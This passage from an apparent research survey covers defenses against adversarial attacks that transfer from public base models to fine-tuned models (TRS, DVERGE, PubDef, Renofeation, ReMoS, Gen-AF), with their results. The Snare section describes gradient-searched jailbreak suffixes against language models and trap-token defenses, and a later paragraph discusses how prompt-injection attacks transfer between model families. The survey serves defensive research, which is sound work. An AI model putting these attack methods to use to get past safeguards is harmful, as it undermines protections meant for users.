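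The TRS guarantee is harder to apply to a fine-tuned model and its base. Its β and B must hold for both models, and the owner can't smooth the base. If the base's gradients are long or change quickly, the denominator becomes negative and the theorem gives no limit. The theorem also covers only attacks that fool both models, but someone attacking a fine-tuned model doesn't need to fool the base. Ban and Dong's simplest attack, for example, caused far more errors on fine-tuned models than on the base's own task.

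The similarity penalty can also be difficult to apply because it compares loss gradients for the same label, and a base trained on ImageNet may have no labels for the owner's classes. The owner could give the base a new final layer and train it on the private data, but the gradient would then depend on that layer. DVERGE avoids this because it needs only the base's activations.

### A test against public models

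Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PUBDEF*, tested versions of DVERGE and TRS that included adversarial training against attackers who use models downloaded from the internet. They collected 24 public models for each dataset and applied 11 attack algorithms to each model, giving 264 attacks per dataset. In the table below, attacked accuracy is the accuracy under the most damaging attack, and the last column is the drop in accuracy divided by clean accuracy. All figures are percentages for CIFAR-10.

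| Defense | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 0.0 | 100 |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6 | 59.6 | 32 |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9 | 66.7 | 23 |
| Best adversarial training alone | 85.3 | 68.8 | 19 |

On this test, training for different weaknesses gained about 2 points of clean accuracy and lost 2 to 9 points under attack. An owner who already planned to use adversarial training would have little reason to add either method. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the added objectives, because the last row is the best published model with a particular network design, and its training recipe may be better in other ways.

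Results on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, were less consistent. TRS kept 39.1 percent accuracy under attack, compared with 32.8 percent for adversarial training alone, but its clean accuracy was about 5 points lower. DVERGE learned very little, reaching only 6.3 percent clean accuracy. Sitawarin and colleagues didn't run either method on ImageNet because combining ensembles with adversarial training took too much computation.

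The public models in this test performed the same task as the target, but none of them was its base. DVERGE and TRS also didn't train against them, since both methods only separate an ensemble's members from one another. The members may have had different weaknesses that were all still present among the 24 varied public models. The result is therefore evidence against relying on diversity within an ensemble, but it doesn't show how well training against one known base would protect a model.

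### Snare: traps for attacks on language models

*Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense for language models that seems to stop attacks developed on the public base model, although its training objective doesn't include the base. These attacks add a short string of text, called a suffix, to a harmful request, and the attacker uses an automated search to improve the suffix until the model complies.

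Snare trains a LoRA adapter on the base. The defender picks 100 trap tokens, which are rare pieces of text that seldom appear in ordinary messages. During training, Snare takes random suffixes and makes a second version of each with a trap token inserted. Four loss terms then shape how the model responds:

- The harmful answer should be more likely with the trap token than without it, which draws the attacker's search toward the trap.
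- The gradient should favor trap tokens over all other substitutions.
- The harmful answer's loss should nevertheless stay above a set level when a trap token is present, so that reaching the trap doesn't reliably produce a harmful answer.
- The model should prefer a harmless reply that doesn't sound like a refusal. Some attacks stop searching as soon as refusals disappear, so they stop too early.

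Another term preserves performance on ordinary instructions. The goal is for a search either to get stuck or to succeed with a suffix full of trap tokens, which a simple count can detect.

Du and colleagues tested Snare on three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Suffixes optimized on each base often worked on that base, but their success rate fell to zero on the version with the adapter. That would be complete decoupling against an attacker who has only the base.

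The reported success rate leaves out harmful answers whose prompts the defender could trace. When attackers used the same method directly on the defended models, 91 of 300 attempts produced harmful answers, but the reported success rate was zero because all 91 contained enough trap tokens to be traced. Tracing prevents harm only if the owner blocks the flagged prompts or withholds the answers. Suffixes made on the base should rarely contain trap tokens, and in one test on an undefended model, none of the optimized suffixes did. The suffixes made on the base therefore probably did fail to produce harmful answers.

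It is less clear that the traps caused the failure, because suffixes can be brittle and some might have stopped working after any fine-tuning. The natural control is an ordinary LoRA adapter trained on the same base and attacked with the same suffixes. Du and colleagues did compare Snare with plain training to refuse harmful requests, using another attack. Refusal training cut that attack's success from 49 to 20 percent on one model and from 29 to 14 percent on another, but had no effect on the third, while Snare brought all three to 1 percent or less. In a separate test, removing any one of the four trap terms left success at 1 percent or below, so no single term seems essential for blocking attacks.

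Snare adds only about 16 megabytes of memory and no noticeable delay. Its effect on ability varied. The three models lost 0.7, 1.5 and 4.2 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On a set of school science questions, one model gained 6.2 points while the other two lost 2.0 and 4.2.

The adaptive attackers all used one gradient-guided search on one model, Qwen-2.5-7B. Some knew between 20 and 100 percent of the trap tokens and avoided them. Others added a penalty for using trap tokens, or ran the search for up to 4,000 steps instead of the usual 500. None succeeded. These attackers had more access than someone who holds only the base, because they could compute gradients on the defended model. But their search was fairly weak, succeeding in 28 percent of attempts against the undefended model, compared with 94 percent for a local-search attack in the same study. That stronger attack was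 not adapted to the traps, but it still got untraced harmful answers in 5 percent of attempts against the defended model.

These tests also don't cover an attacker who trains a separate Snare adapter on the public base, searches for suffixes there and sends them to the target. This may be no harder than attacking the target directly, because Snare works partly by misleading searches that use the defended model's gradients. A surrogate trained with different trap tokens, or without some of the loss terms, could give the attacker a more useful gradient. Suffixes made on the base itself failed, which is some evidence against this, but an attacker could build many other surrogates from the base.

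## Starting from random weights and copying features: Renofeation

The neuron-distance defense starts from the base's weights and penalizes the model for computing features similar to the base's. *Renofeation*, by Chin, Zhang and Marculescu, instead starts from random weights and rewards the new network for computing the same features as the base. The name is short for retraining with noisy feature distillation, where distillation means training one network to imitate another.

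Renofeation trains a model to imitate the base's features, but as a defense it relies on the imitation being incomplete. A network can match those features on a few thousand training photographs and still respond differently to an altered photograph that it never saw in training.

Chin and colleagues tested the method against an attack by Rezaei and Liu that needs only the base. The attack alters an image until one neuron in the base's last hidden layer becomes extremely active while the others stay inactive. It could change each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, much more than in the ensemble tests described earlier. The attack success rate here is the share of images that a model classifies correctly at first and misclassifies after the attack.

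The team first trained 25 models with a small image network called ResNet-18, using five training methods on five datasets, and measured how far each model's weights and features were from the base's. The attack tended to succeed less often against models that were farther away by either measure. The models trained from random weights were the hardest to attack but also much less accurate, so the team looked for a way to recover the accuracy.

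### Matching features loosely

Renofeation trains the new network on the owner's data with this loss:

cross-entropy + λ × Σ ‖f(x, θ) − f(x, θ₀)‖²

Here x is a training image, θ is the new network's weights, and θ₀ is the base's weights. The function f gives the features at one layer, the sum runs over several layers, and λ sets how much the feature term counts. That term comes from DELTA, an earlier method that starts from the base's weights and adds the term to ordinary fine-tuning to improve accuracy.

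If the new network's features matched the base's too closely, it would respond to altered images as the base does. Chin and colleagues loosen the match with dropout and weight averaging. Dropout blanks out a random 10 percent of the feature channels during training. They suspect that attacks exploit features that work only in combination, and dropout makes such combinations harder to copy. Weight averaging continues training for another 30,000 steps, saves the weights every 500 steps and averages the saved copies. An averaged network usually fits the training objective a little less closely but does at least as well on new images. Together, the two techniques increased the feature mismatch by 14 to 50 percent, depending on the dataset.

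Fine-tuning with DELTA and a smaller λ did not consistently achieve the same result. Chin and colleagues tried a range of values, and attack success stayed high on three of the five datasets. They ran this test on models that started from the base's weights, so a smaller λ might still work from a random start.

### How much weakness comes with the weights

On Stanford Dogs, a set of photographs of 120 dog breeds, ordinary fine-tuning gave 81.84 percent accuracy and 89.36 percent attack success. Training from scratch cut attack success to 5.99 percent, but accuracy fell to 70.77 percent. Starting from random weights and matching the base's features raised accuracy to 82.49 percent, slightly above fine-tuning, but also raised attack success to 37.93 percent. The full method, which adds dropout and weight averaging, lowered attack success to 9.83 percent and accuracy to 78.11 percent.

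Averages over all five datasets, in percent:

| Training method | Starting weights | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Base | 81.6 | 56.5 |
| Feature matching (DELTA) | Base | 83.0 | 74.3 |
| From scratch | Random | 67.9 | 5.5 |
| Feature matching | Random | 81.7 | 31.8 |
| Renofeation | Random | 81.7 | 6.9 |

With feature matching in place, replacing the base's weights with random ones cut attack success by about 42 points and lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points. Removing feature matching as well cut attack success by another 26 points, but accuracy fell by 14 points. This suggests that more of the vulnerability came from the weights than from the features, and that copying the features alone could transfer most of the useful knowledge. Chin and colleagues mainly compare Renofeation with DELTA, reporting a drop in attack success from 74.3 to 6.9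 percent, but DELTA is easier to attack than an ordinary fine-tuned model. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the drop is from 56.5 to 6.9 percent.

The relative contributions of weights and features to attack success varied by task. On photographs of human actions, attacks succeeded 60.8 percent of the time against networks that started from random weights and copied features, not far below the 73.8 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. On flowers, the two figures were almost equal, at about 14 percent. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the networks that started from random weights trained for 90,000 steps and the others for 30,000.

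A similar pattern appears in language models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that a model's preference for an animal can pass to another model through seemingly unrelated number sequences. The preference passed far more strongly when both models came from the same pretrained model, but it sometimes passed even between models with different starting weights.

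Renofeation's accuracy was higher than DELTA's on birds (79.03 against 78.75 percent) and human actions (79.07 against 77.69 percent). It was 0.3 points lower on flowers, 1.6 lower on indoor scenes and 6.3 lower on dogs. Renofeation was noticeably less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning only on dogs. The dog photographs are a subset of ImageNet, which the base was trained on, and Chin and colleagues suspect that matching features on so few images can't recover everything the base learned about dogs. The gap on dogs grew to 8 points with the larger ResNet-101, although average attack success on that model was below 5 percent.

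Within each dataset, matching the base's features less closely generally made the attack less successful. Across datasets, however, the distance between a model's features and the base's was a poor guide to safety. Before Chin and colleagues added dropout and averaging, the flower model's features were the closest to the base's of all five, yet the attack succeeded against it only 14 percent of the time. The action model's features were somewhat farther away, and the attack succeeded against it 61 percent of the time. An owner therefore can't choose a safe distance on one task and apply it to another.

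### Other attacks and attackers who copy the defense

Rezaei and Liu's attack exaggerates one feature of the base, and a network trained from scratch may have no close equivalent of that feature. The very low success rates may therefore be due as much to the choice of attack as to starting from random weights.

Results with another attack were much less encouraging. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested whether images altered to fool one ImageNet classifier also fooled smaller networks trained for the same task. The images fooled an independently trained network 44.2 percent of the time. They fooled networks distilled from the original classifier between 48 and 52 percent of the time, depending on whether the training copied its outputs or its features. Distillation passed on some extra weakness, but most of the transfer happened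 without it. These rates count only images that fooled the original classifier, and the shared task probably made transfer easier than it would be against a fine-tuned model with a new task. Even so, the results show that random starting weights don't guarantee protection.

The extra weakness disappeared when Ojha and colleagues distilled a vision transformer into a convolutional network, which was then about as easy to fool as an independent one. An owner might therefore gain some protection by changing the type of network as well as the weights. But Renofeation compares features layer by layer, so it would need a way to match features between the two designs.

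Chin and colleagues didn't test an attacker who reruns their method, and their 2021 revision still uses only Rezaei and Liu's attack. Such an attacker can't know the owner's random starting weights, but every run trains the network to match the same public features, so the attacker's copy could resemble the protected model more than an unrelated network would. Finding suitable images may again be an obstacle, but building the copy is practical for small networks. *Teach Me to Trick* (2025) reports that attacks made on a network distilled from several public models can transfer at least as well as attacks made on the whole group, with much less computation. Until someone tests such copies against Renofeation, its protection against an adaptive attacker is unknown.

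In *ReMoS*, the main follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) retested the method, but they also crafted their attacks on the base, so they didn't fill this gap. They confirmed that feature matching from random weights improves on training from scratch, but found it less accurate than fine-tuning, especially on the larger ResNet-50. In Chin and colleagues' tests, by contrast, Renofeation with ResNet-50 had matched or beaten DELTA on three of the five datasets.

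Training time may explain much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained every method for 30,000 steps, while the original Renofeation tests used 90,000, plus 30,000 for averaging. In Zhang's tests, networks trained from scratch reached only 58 percent of the accuracy of fine-tuned ones, compared with about 83 percent in the original ResNet-18 tests, which suggests that Zhang's networks were undertrained. Zhang and colleagues also used a higher learning rate for the networks with random weights, so training time may not be the only cause. An owner who can't train for longer will probably get the less favorable result.

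### Keeping only part of the base

ReMoS is a compromise between keeping all the base's weights and discarding them. It runs the owner's data through the base and records how often each neuron is active. In choosing which weights to keep, it favors those that connect frequently active neurons and, among those, smaller weights, on the theory that large weights carry more of the base's general knowledge, including its flaws. It sets the remaining weights to zero and fine-tunes the network. On the five image datasets that Chin and colleagues had used, it removed at least three quarters of the errors that Rezaei and Liu's attack caused in fine-tuned models, while reducing accuracy by less than 2 percent. Training took about as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

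Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering*, instead search directly for the weights to keep, minimizing the error on the owner's task plus a penalty for each weight kept. The resulting models kept about 10 percent of the original weights on average and inherited 57 percent fewer defects than models that reused the whole base.

Wu and colleagues also make the two-class checkers described earlier, which they call distilled differentiators, by removing connections from the base. Suppose an attacker alters a photo of Ana so that a face recognizer labels it Ben. The system then randomly picks five differentiators that compare Ben with someone else and accepts the label only if all five output "Ben".

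With 83 people, Ben appears in 82 differentiators, only one of which was trained to tell Ben from Ana. The system usually won't pick that one. The others choose between Ben and a third person, and if the altered photo looks like neither, their answers may be close to random. Five random answers would all be "Ben" about 3 percent of the time (1 in 32). The measured success rate for targeted attacks was 6.1 percent, so this rough calculation may explain much of the protection.

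The results below are percentages without and with the differentiators. An attack succeeds only if the altered image passes all five checks.

| Task | Clean accuracy | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces of 83 people | 98.1 → 91.6 | 92.5 → 6.1 | 99.8 → 8.5 |
| Traffic signs | 96.5 → 92.9 | 43.5 → 5.6 | 95.2 → 8.1 |

This is much better protection against untargeted attacks than the neuron-distance defense gave on the same tasks, although the accuracy loss on faces is larger. More checks would catch more attacks but also reject more genuine images. The differentiators reuse the base's weights and need about 3 percent more memory, but on one processor core they raised the time per image from 0.54 to 2.11 seconds.

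The success rates count a rejection as a success for the defender, although a rejection also helps someone who only wants to avoid recognition. Wu and colleagues describe a version in which the differentiators vote on the correct label. It classified about 91 percent of altered faces correctly, but it needs a differentiator for every pair of classes, or 3,403 for 83 people.

Unlike Chin and colleagues, Wu and colleagues tested attackers who knew the defense. Most untargeted attacks on faces succeeded once the attacker had the exact pruned networks, so pruning left much of the base's weakness in place for an attacker who could reproduce the pruning.

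### The cost for large models

Renofeation is practical for a small image classifier. It trains for 120,000 steps, four times as many as Chin and colleagues used for fine-tuning, and each step also runs the base to compute the features that the new network has to match. With 64 images per step, training goes through the flower dataset's roughly 2,000 training images more than 3,700 times. Long training seems to be common in this kind of imitation. *Knowledge distillation* (2021), which tested datasets with as few as 1,020 training images, found that distillation works best when training is long and both networks are given the same version of each image.

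The method also works fairly well with less data. When Chin and colleagues kept only a third of each dataset, Renofeation averaged 73 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for DELTA and 39 percent for training from scratch. Attacks on the Renofeation models succeeded about 9 percent of the time on average.

Renofeation is much harder to apply to a large language model. The model's makers may have trained it on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), while an owner may have only a few thousand example conversations. A randomly initialized network could learn to match the base's features on those conversations without learning the grammar, facts and skills needed for other conversations. The owner could add general text to the training data, but that would bring the cost much closer to that of training a new language model.

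Current methods for building smaller language models save money by keeping weights from a larger one. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes a Polish language model made by removing parts of a larger model and training the remaining network to imitate the original. It reports that Minitron, the method it builds on, needs less than 3 percent of the original training data. For a base trained on 10 trillion tokens, 3 percent would still be 300 billion. An owner who started from random weights would give up the inherited weights that make this saving possible.

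*Small LLMs* (2026) found that a network with inherited weights outperformed one with random initial weights when both trained on the same limited number of tokens. The network trained from scratch could catch up if it got the full token budget of the pruning process and pruning had removed whole structural parts of the inherited network. When pruning had removed individual weights instead, the inherited network stayed ahead. These experiments measured ability, not resistance to attack, but they suggest that discarding a language model's weights would lower its performance by much more than the point or two that Renofeation usually lost on images.

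Zhang and colleagues left Renofeation out of their language tests because it couldn't reach reasonable accuracy there. ReMoS kept about 99 percent of the fine-tuned models' accuracy on two text-classification tasks but protected them less well than it had protected image models. When the attacker had the owner's dataset, the average error rate on attacked text fell from 80 percent with ordinary fine-tuning to 48 percent with ReMoS.

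## Training on attacks made from public models: PubDef

PubDef, which Sitawarin and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, trains the private model on attacks. The owner downloads several public models, uses them to craft adversarial examples, and trains the private model to label those examples correctly. The neuron-distance defense and Renofeation instead change what a network computes and rely on that change to make attacks fail.

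PubDef is designed to defend against an attacker who takes a public model built for the same task as the target, runs a known attack algorithm on it and sends the result to the target. The attacker doesn't train or fine-tune any model or use repeated queries to refine the attack. In a summary of their paper *Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models* (2023), Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues call this threat "weaker" than the ones researchers usually study, but they expect it to be the most common because it takes the fewest resources.

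### Why fixed examples cost less accuracy

Ordinary adversarial training computes new adversarial examples at every step from the model's current weights. If the model learns to classify a dog photo correctly despite one perturbation, the next step searches for another that causes an error. The model therefore has to do this under every perturbation within the size limit, and it stops using many useful patterns as a result.

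PubDef's training examples come from fixed public models, so they don't adapt as the private model learns. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and an attacker with full access can change it in as many independent directions. A few hundred transfer attacks can cover only a few hundred of those directions, so the private model can keep using patterns that only perturbations in the remaining directions would exploit.

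Sitawarin and colleagues proposed this explanation, and their measurements partly support it. Perturbations made on adversarially trained models pointed in similar directions, and for three sample images, about 15 dimensions accounted for 90 percent of the variation among them. But perturbations made on ordinary models had an average cosine similarity of only 0.04, so shared directions can't explain why PubDef also resists those perturbations.

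An earlier method used fixed models for a different reason. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied a fast kind of adversarial training that makes each example in a single gradient step. It found that a network could reduce its training loss without becoming robust, by bending the loss surface around each image so that the network's own gradient became a poor guide for an attack. One ImageNet network trained this way misclassified 26.6 percent of images attacked using its own weights, but about 36 percent of images attacked using an undefended network. Making some of the examples on fixed networks prevented this, because the network in training could not influence those examples. In the paper's best network, the error rate under the worst transfer attack fell from 34.5 to 27.0 percent, while the error rate on ordinary images rose by less than half a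 percentage point.

### The game between attacker and defender

PubDef treats the problem as a game in which the attacker picks a surrogate and an attack algorithm, and the defender picks a model. The defender's score is the model's accuracy on the attacked images.

PubDef began with four public models and one algorithm, a standard multi-step attack called PGD. The defender trained four models, each against attacks from one of the public models, and could choose among them at random. If attacker and defender both played as well as possible, the defender averaged 73.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. A single model trained on all four attacks scored between 90.4 and 96.3 percent, depending on the attack.

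PubDef therefore trains one model with this loss:

L(f(x), y) + Σ πᵢ × L(f(xᵢ), y)

Here f is the private model, x is an ordinary image, y is its correct label, and xᵢ is the image altered by attack i. Each attack pairs one surrogate with one algorithm, and πᵢ is the probability that the attacker chooses it. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the best strategies when the defender can choose any model weights, so the researchers tried several simple rules for setting the probabilities. On CIFAR-10, drawing one attack at random for each training step worked about as well as any other rule. The rule mattered more on ImageNet, where accuracy under attack was 58.6 percent with random drawing and 63.0 percent with more weight given to the attacks that currently caused the highest loss.

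### One public model for each training style

Training on every public model would be expensive, so the owner has to choose a few. Sitawarin and colleagues found that what mattered most was how a public model's makers had trained it, and they sorted models into four groups:

- ordinary training
- adversarial training with a limit on the change to any single pixel
- adversarial training with a limit on the total size of the change
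- training to withstand corruption such as blur and noise

The owner first picks an arbitrary ordinary model and the most robust public model from each other group. After training, the owner tests the private model against attacks from all the public models. If attacks from another member of a group do more damage than those from the chosen model, the owner swaps the two. CIFAR-10 needed no swap, and CIFAR-100 and ImageNet needed one each. Those two datasets had only three groups, because public models trained with a limit on the total change were hard to find.

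Other evidence suggests that training style matters more than network design. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares two networks with the same ResNet-50 design, one ordinary and one robust. Attacks made on the ordinary network fooled the robust one at most 2.2 percent of the time, and attacks in the other direction succeeded at most 6.4 percent of the time.

Leaving a group of public models out of training can greatly reduce PubDef's accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the worst attack fell from 88.6 to 56.9 percent without the corruption-trained model, and to 60.1 percent without the model whose training limited the total change. The most damaging attack always came from the missing group. Adding models from groups already included made little difference, and training on all 24 public models raised accuracy under attack by about one point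 but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about the same amount. If someone publishes a model trained in a new way, PubDef could therefore be much less accurate against attacks made from it until the owner retrains.

### Results against 264 attacks

The main test used the same 24 public models and 11 algorithms per dataset as the test of DVERGE and TRS. The table shows accuracy in percent, and accuracy under attack is again for the most damaging of the 264 combinations of model and algorithm. The adversarially trained networks are the best published ones with the same design as PubDef's.

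| Dataset | Undefended, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked | PubDef, clean | PubDef, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3 | 85.3 | 68.8 | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5 | 68.8 | 32.8 | 76.2 | 50.8 |
| ImageNet | 80.4 | 63.0 | 36.2 | 78.6 | 63.0 |

The undefended networks scored zero under attack on all three datasets. On ImageNet, PubDef was as accurate under its worst attack as the adversarially trained network was on ordinary images.

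The test picks one combination for the whole dataset, which favors the defender compared with picking the worst one for each image. An attacker who can submit several versions of the same photo, each made on a different surrogate, would probably succeed more often than the attacks in this test. The DVERGE tests were stricter in this respect.

PubDef trained on only three or four of the 264 attacks. Its accuracy under the worst attack overall was lower than its accuracy on those by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet. This is good generalization, but the defender had already used the other public models to decide on swaps, so they weren't entirely new. A stricter test would use models published after the defense was finished.

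Generalizing to new attack algorithms may also be harder on other tasks. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) reports that PGD attacks almost never succeeded against detectors trained on them, but a simpler one-step attack still succeeded up to 43 percent of the time. It also reports signs that training on too many surrogates and attacks can do harm.

Sitawarin and colleagues compared PubDef with a version of TRS, a method that penalizes resemblance between models. They froze the public models and trained only the private one to differ from them. This version reached 86.1 percent clean accuracy and 49.9 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, both far below PubDef. Training on the attacks seems to be a much more effective way to use a fixed surrogate than training the private model's gradients to differ from the surrogate's.

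PubDef also takes less time than ordinary adversarial training, because the owner makes the attacks once and can reuse them. Let T be the time ordinary adversarial training takes for one pass through the data. PubDef takes 16T to make the attacks and then 0.2T per pass, so 50 passes take 26T instead of 50T. *MAPE* (2026) extends reuse across classifiers by training a separate defensive network on perturbations from two substitute models and then using it to protect other classifiers without retraining. This could suit an owner who has fine-tuned one base for many tasks, although the test covered only classifiers with the same task as the substitutes.

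### Stronger attacks from the same public models

An attacker can also combine several surrogates to look for a perturbation that fools all of them. Sitawarin and colleagues tried this with groups of four public models on CIFAR-10. PubDef's accuracy was 91.7 percent, higher than under the best attack from a single model. The team left more sophisticated combinations to future work.

Such combinations have since improved. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) draw four surrogates at random from a pool of 20 at each step of the attack. This takes no more computation than using the same four throughout. With a basic attack algorithm, the random draws raised the average success rate against eight ImageNet targets from 72.6 to 88.4 percent, measured on images that every model had classified correctly before the attack. Against Tramèr's best network, the rate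 rose from 69.1 to 89.6 percent.

That network had already lost most of its protection. An amended version of *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that an attack published in 2020 cut its accuracy to 22 percent. Tramèr and colleagues had proved that their method limits the damage from future attacks only if those attacks are not "much stronger", on average, than the ones used in training. The same condition applies to PubDef, because its training examples also come from a fixed list of attacks. PubDef trains on stronger attacks from a wider range of models, so it may hold up better, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

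### Attackers outside the assumptions

PubDef gives no protection against an attacker who has the private weights. PGD with enough steps reduced its accuracy to zero. In terms of the earlier calculation, PubDef evidently doesn't shrink the gradient enough to stop a direct attack, so its protection depends on the attacker not knowing which direction to perturb the input.

An attacker can find that direction by querying the target repeatedly. Sitawarin and colleagues ran an attack that uses the target's confidence scores to search for a perturbation. Under this attack, with 1,000 queries per image, PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 8.8 percent, compared with 67.3 percent for the adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100 it fell to 0.3 percent, slightly lower than an undefended network's.

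They then added random noise to each input, an existing defense that makes the scores less informative. With the larger of two noise levels, PubDef kept 79.8 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 queries, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell to 88.9 percent. The undefended network with the same noise kept 66.2 percent, so the noise provided most of the protection. The adversarially trained network with noise kept 78.9 percent, almost as much as PubDef.

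The most serious omission for decoupling is an attacker who trains a surrogate. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could collect a training set, perhaps using the target to label it, and might then bypass the defense, but they didn't measure how well this works. The rule for choosing public models is known, so an attacker could follow it to train a copy of PubDef. The copy would learn to resist much the same perturbations as the target and might also share its remaining weaknesses. Attackers who used copies of DVERGE gained a large advantage this way.

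Studies of ordinary adversarial training suggest that a similarly defended surrogate helps the attacker, though estimates of the benefit vary. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine attacks on 181 models. Against defended targets on CIFAR-10, even the least effective of three defended surrogates lowered accuracy by 4.6 points more than undefended ones did. On ImageNet the difference was 1.7 points. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports a stronger effect and describes adversarially trained models as "surprisingly fragile" to attacks made on one another. In contrast, Djilani and Ghamizi (2024), in *RobustBlack*, found that even advanced attacks had little success against simple adversarially trained models, although matching the surrogate's robustness to the target's could change the success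 rate considerably.

PubDef's main test included 12 robustly trained public models, so it covers some of this risk. None of these studies attacked PubDef through a copy of itself.

### When the target descends from one known base

PubDef's loss needs only altered inputs and their correct labels, so an owner could use it unchanged while fine-tuning a base. Making the altered inputs is harder, because PGD raises a surrogate's loss on the correct label, and a base trained for another task may lack the owner's labels. As with TRS's similarity penalty, the owner could solve this by giving the base a new final layer.

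The owner could also disturb the base's features directly, as Ban and Dong did, which requires no labels. Using only one of these methods would be risky, because PubDef did badly on CIFAR-10 when its training left out an important kind of surrogate. For the same reason, the owner might also train on attacks made from copies of the base fine-tuned in different ways, such as with LoRA or adversarial training, to stand in for surrogates that an attacker could train.

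Training against the base alone would probably not be enough. When Sitawarin and colleagues trained PubDef against a single public model on CIFAR-10, the better choices, a corruption-trained model and an adversarially trained one, gave a little over 55 percent accuracy under the worst attack, compared with 88.6 percent for the full set. Many bases have had only ordinary training.

The loss of accuracy could also be larger than in PubDef's tests because a fine-tuned model starts with the base's features, as noted for DVERGE. Some of the public models in the CIFAR-10 test had been fine-tuned from a base, but the target apparently started from random weights and could learn other patterns. It may also matter that the most damaging attack on the ImageNet model, a ResNet-50, came from another ResNet-50, since a fine-tuned target usually has the same design as its base and starts from the base's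 weights.

PubDef may protect less well when each class has few training images. The worst attack removed about 8 percent of its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 (roughly 5,000 training images per class), 20 percent on ImageNet (roughly 1,300) and 33 percent on CIFAR-100 (roughly 500). These three datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't establish the cause, but many owners who fine-tune a base have far fewer than 500 images per class.

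For language models, training on attacks from the base's own family may matter more than training on attacks from a variety of public models. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) studied defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. An attack developed on a defended version of Meta's Llama 3 succeeded 63.9 percent of the time against a similarly defended version of Llama 3.1, while attacks developed on Mistral and Qwen models never succeeded. So an owner who fine-tunes Llama might need to train mainly on attacks from Llama and its relatives. But the successful attack was developed on a defended model, so training only on attacks from the undefended base could miss the most dangerous ones.

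## Adversarial fine-tuning of the whole model: Gen-AF

PubDef trains a model to resist attacks made on a chosen set of public models. Adversarial fine-tuning is a more ambitious defense, in which the owner fine-tunes the base with adversarial training and hopes the result will resist any small perturbation, whether the attacker crafts it on the base, another surrogate or the private model itself. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapted this idea to models built on a public encoder. An encoder is the main body of a network, which turns an image into features, and a small classifier on top turns the features into a label.

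Gen-AF is short for genetic evolution-nurtured adversarial fine-tuning. The "genes" are the abilities that the fine-tuned model inherits from the encoder, and the method involves no genetic algorithm. Most of the tests use a base-only attacker who doesn't know the owner's task.

### Simpler defenses that failed

Before designing Gen-AF, Zhou and colleagues took a traffic-sign classifier built from an ImageNet encoder and tried several defenses that need less computation. They tested these against Ban and Dong's attack and a newer one called AdvEncoder, which alters the fine detail of an image. Both attacks add the same pattern to every image. Attack success is the share of altered images that the classifier labels differently from the originals, whether or not the original label was right.

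Filtering the inputs did little to stop the attacks. The team tried 19 ways of altering an image before classifying it, including noise, blur and compression. Even at the harshest setting, AdvEncoder succeeded more than 40 percent of the time against every filter, and Ban and Dong's attack succeeded more than 55 percent of the time against all but one. Artificial fog and snow also cut accuracy on ordinary images by more than 50 percent on average, even at the mildest setting.

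Pruning weakened the attacks only slightly until it removed at least 60 percent of the encoder's weights, and by then accuracy had fallen by nearly 30 percent. Distilling the encoder into a new one left average attack success above 50 percent. ReMoS and Renofeation got much better results from more careful versions of these two ideas, but their tests used Rezaei and Liu's attack, which may explain some of the difference.

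Adversarially training only the classifier, with the encoder frozen, also left average attack success above 50 percent and lowered accuracy on ordinary images. Zhou and colleagues call the attacker's position here "quasi-white-box", meaning that it is almost as good as having the private weights.

A short calculation shows why. Let J be the table of derivatives that gives the change in each feature when each pixel changes, and let c be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features. A small perturbation d changes the features by J d, so

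rise in loss ≈ c · (J d)

When the encoder is frozen, the attacker can compute J exactly from the public weights. Only c is private, and the attacker can estimate it by training another classifier on the same encoder, or can choose a d that changes the features so much that almost any classifier's output would change. Adversarial training of the classifier changes c but not J, so it can make the classifier rely less on easily disturbed features but can't make those features harder to disturb. If most of the useful features are easily disturbed, the classifier must either ignore them or remain easy to fool.

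### Gen-AF's two stages

The owner therefore has to retrain the encoder, which risks destroying the knowledge that made it useful. In its first stage, Gen-AF trains the whole network on adversarial examples, with a learning rate of 0.0001 for the encoder and 0.005 for the classifier, so that the classifier can learn the new task quickly while the encoder changes slowly.

The first stage also adds a penalty that preserves the relations among images. For each pair of training images, Gen-AF computes a number w between 0 and 1 from how similar their features are, relative to the other images. It computes the same number, w′, for the altered versions of the two images. The penalty is

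Σ [w log(w / w′) + (1 − w) log((1 − w) / (1 − w′))]

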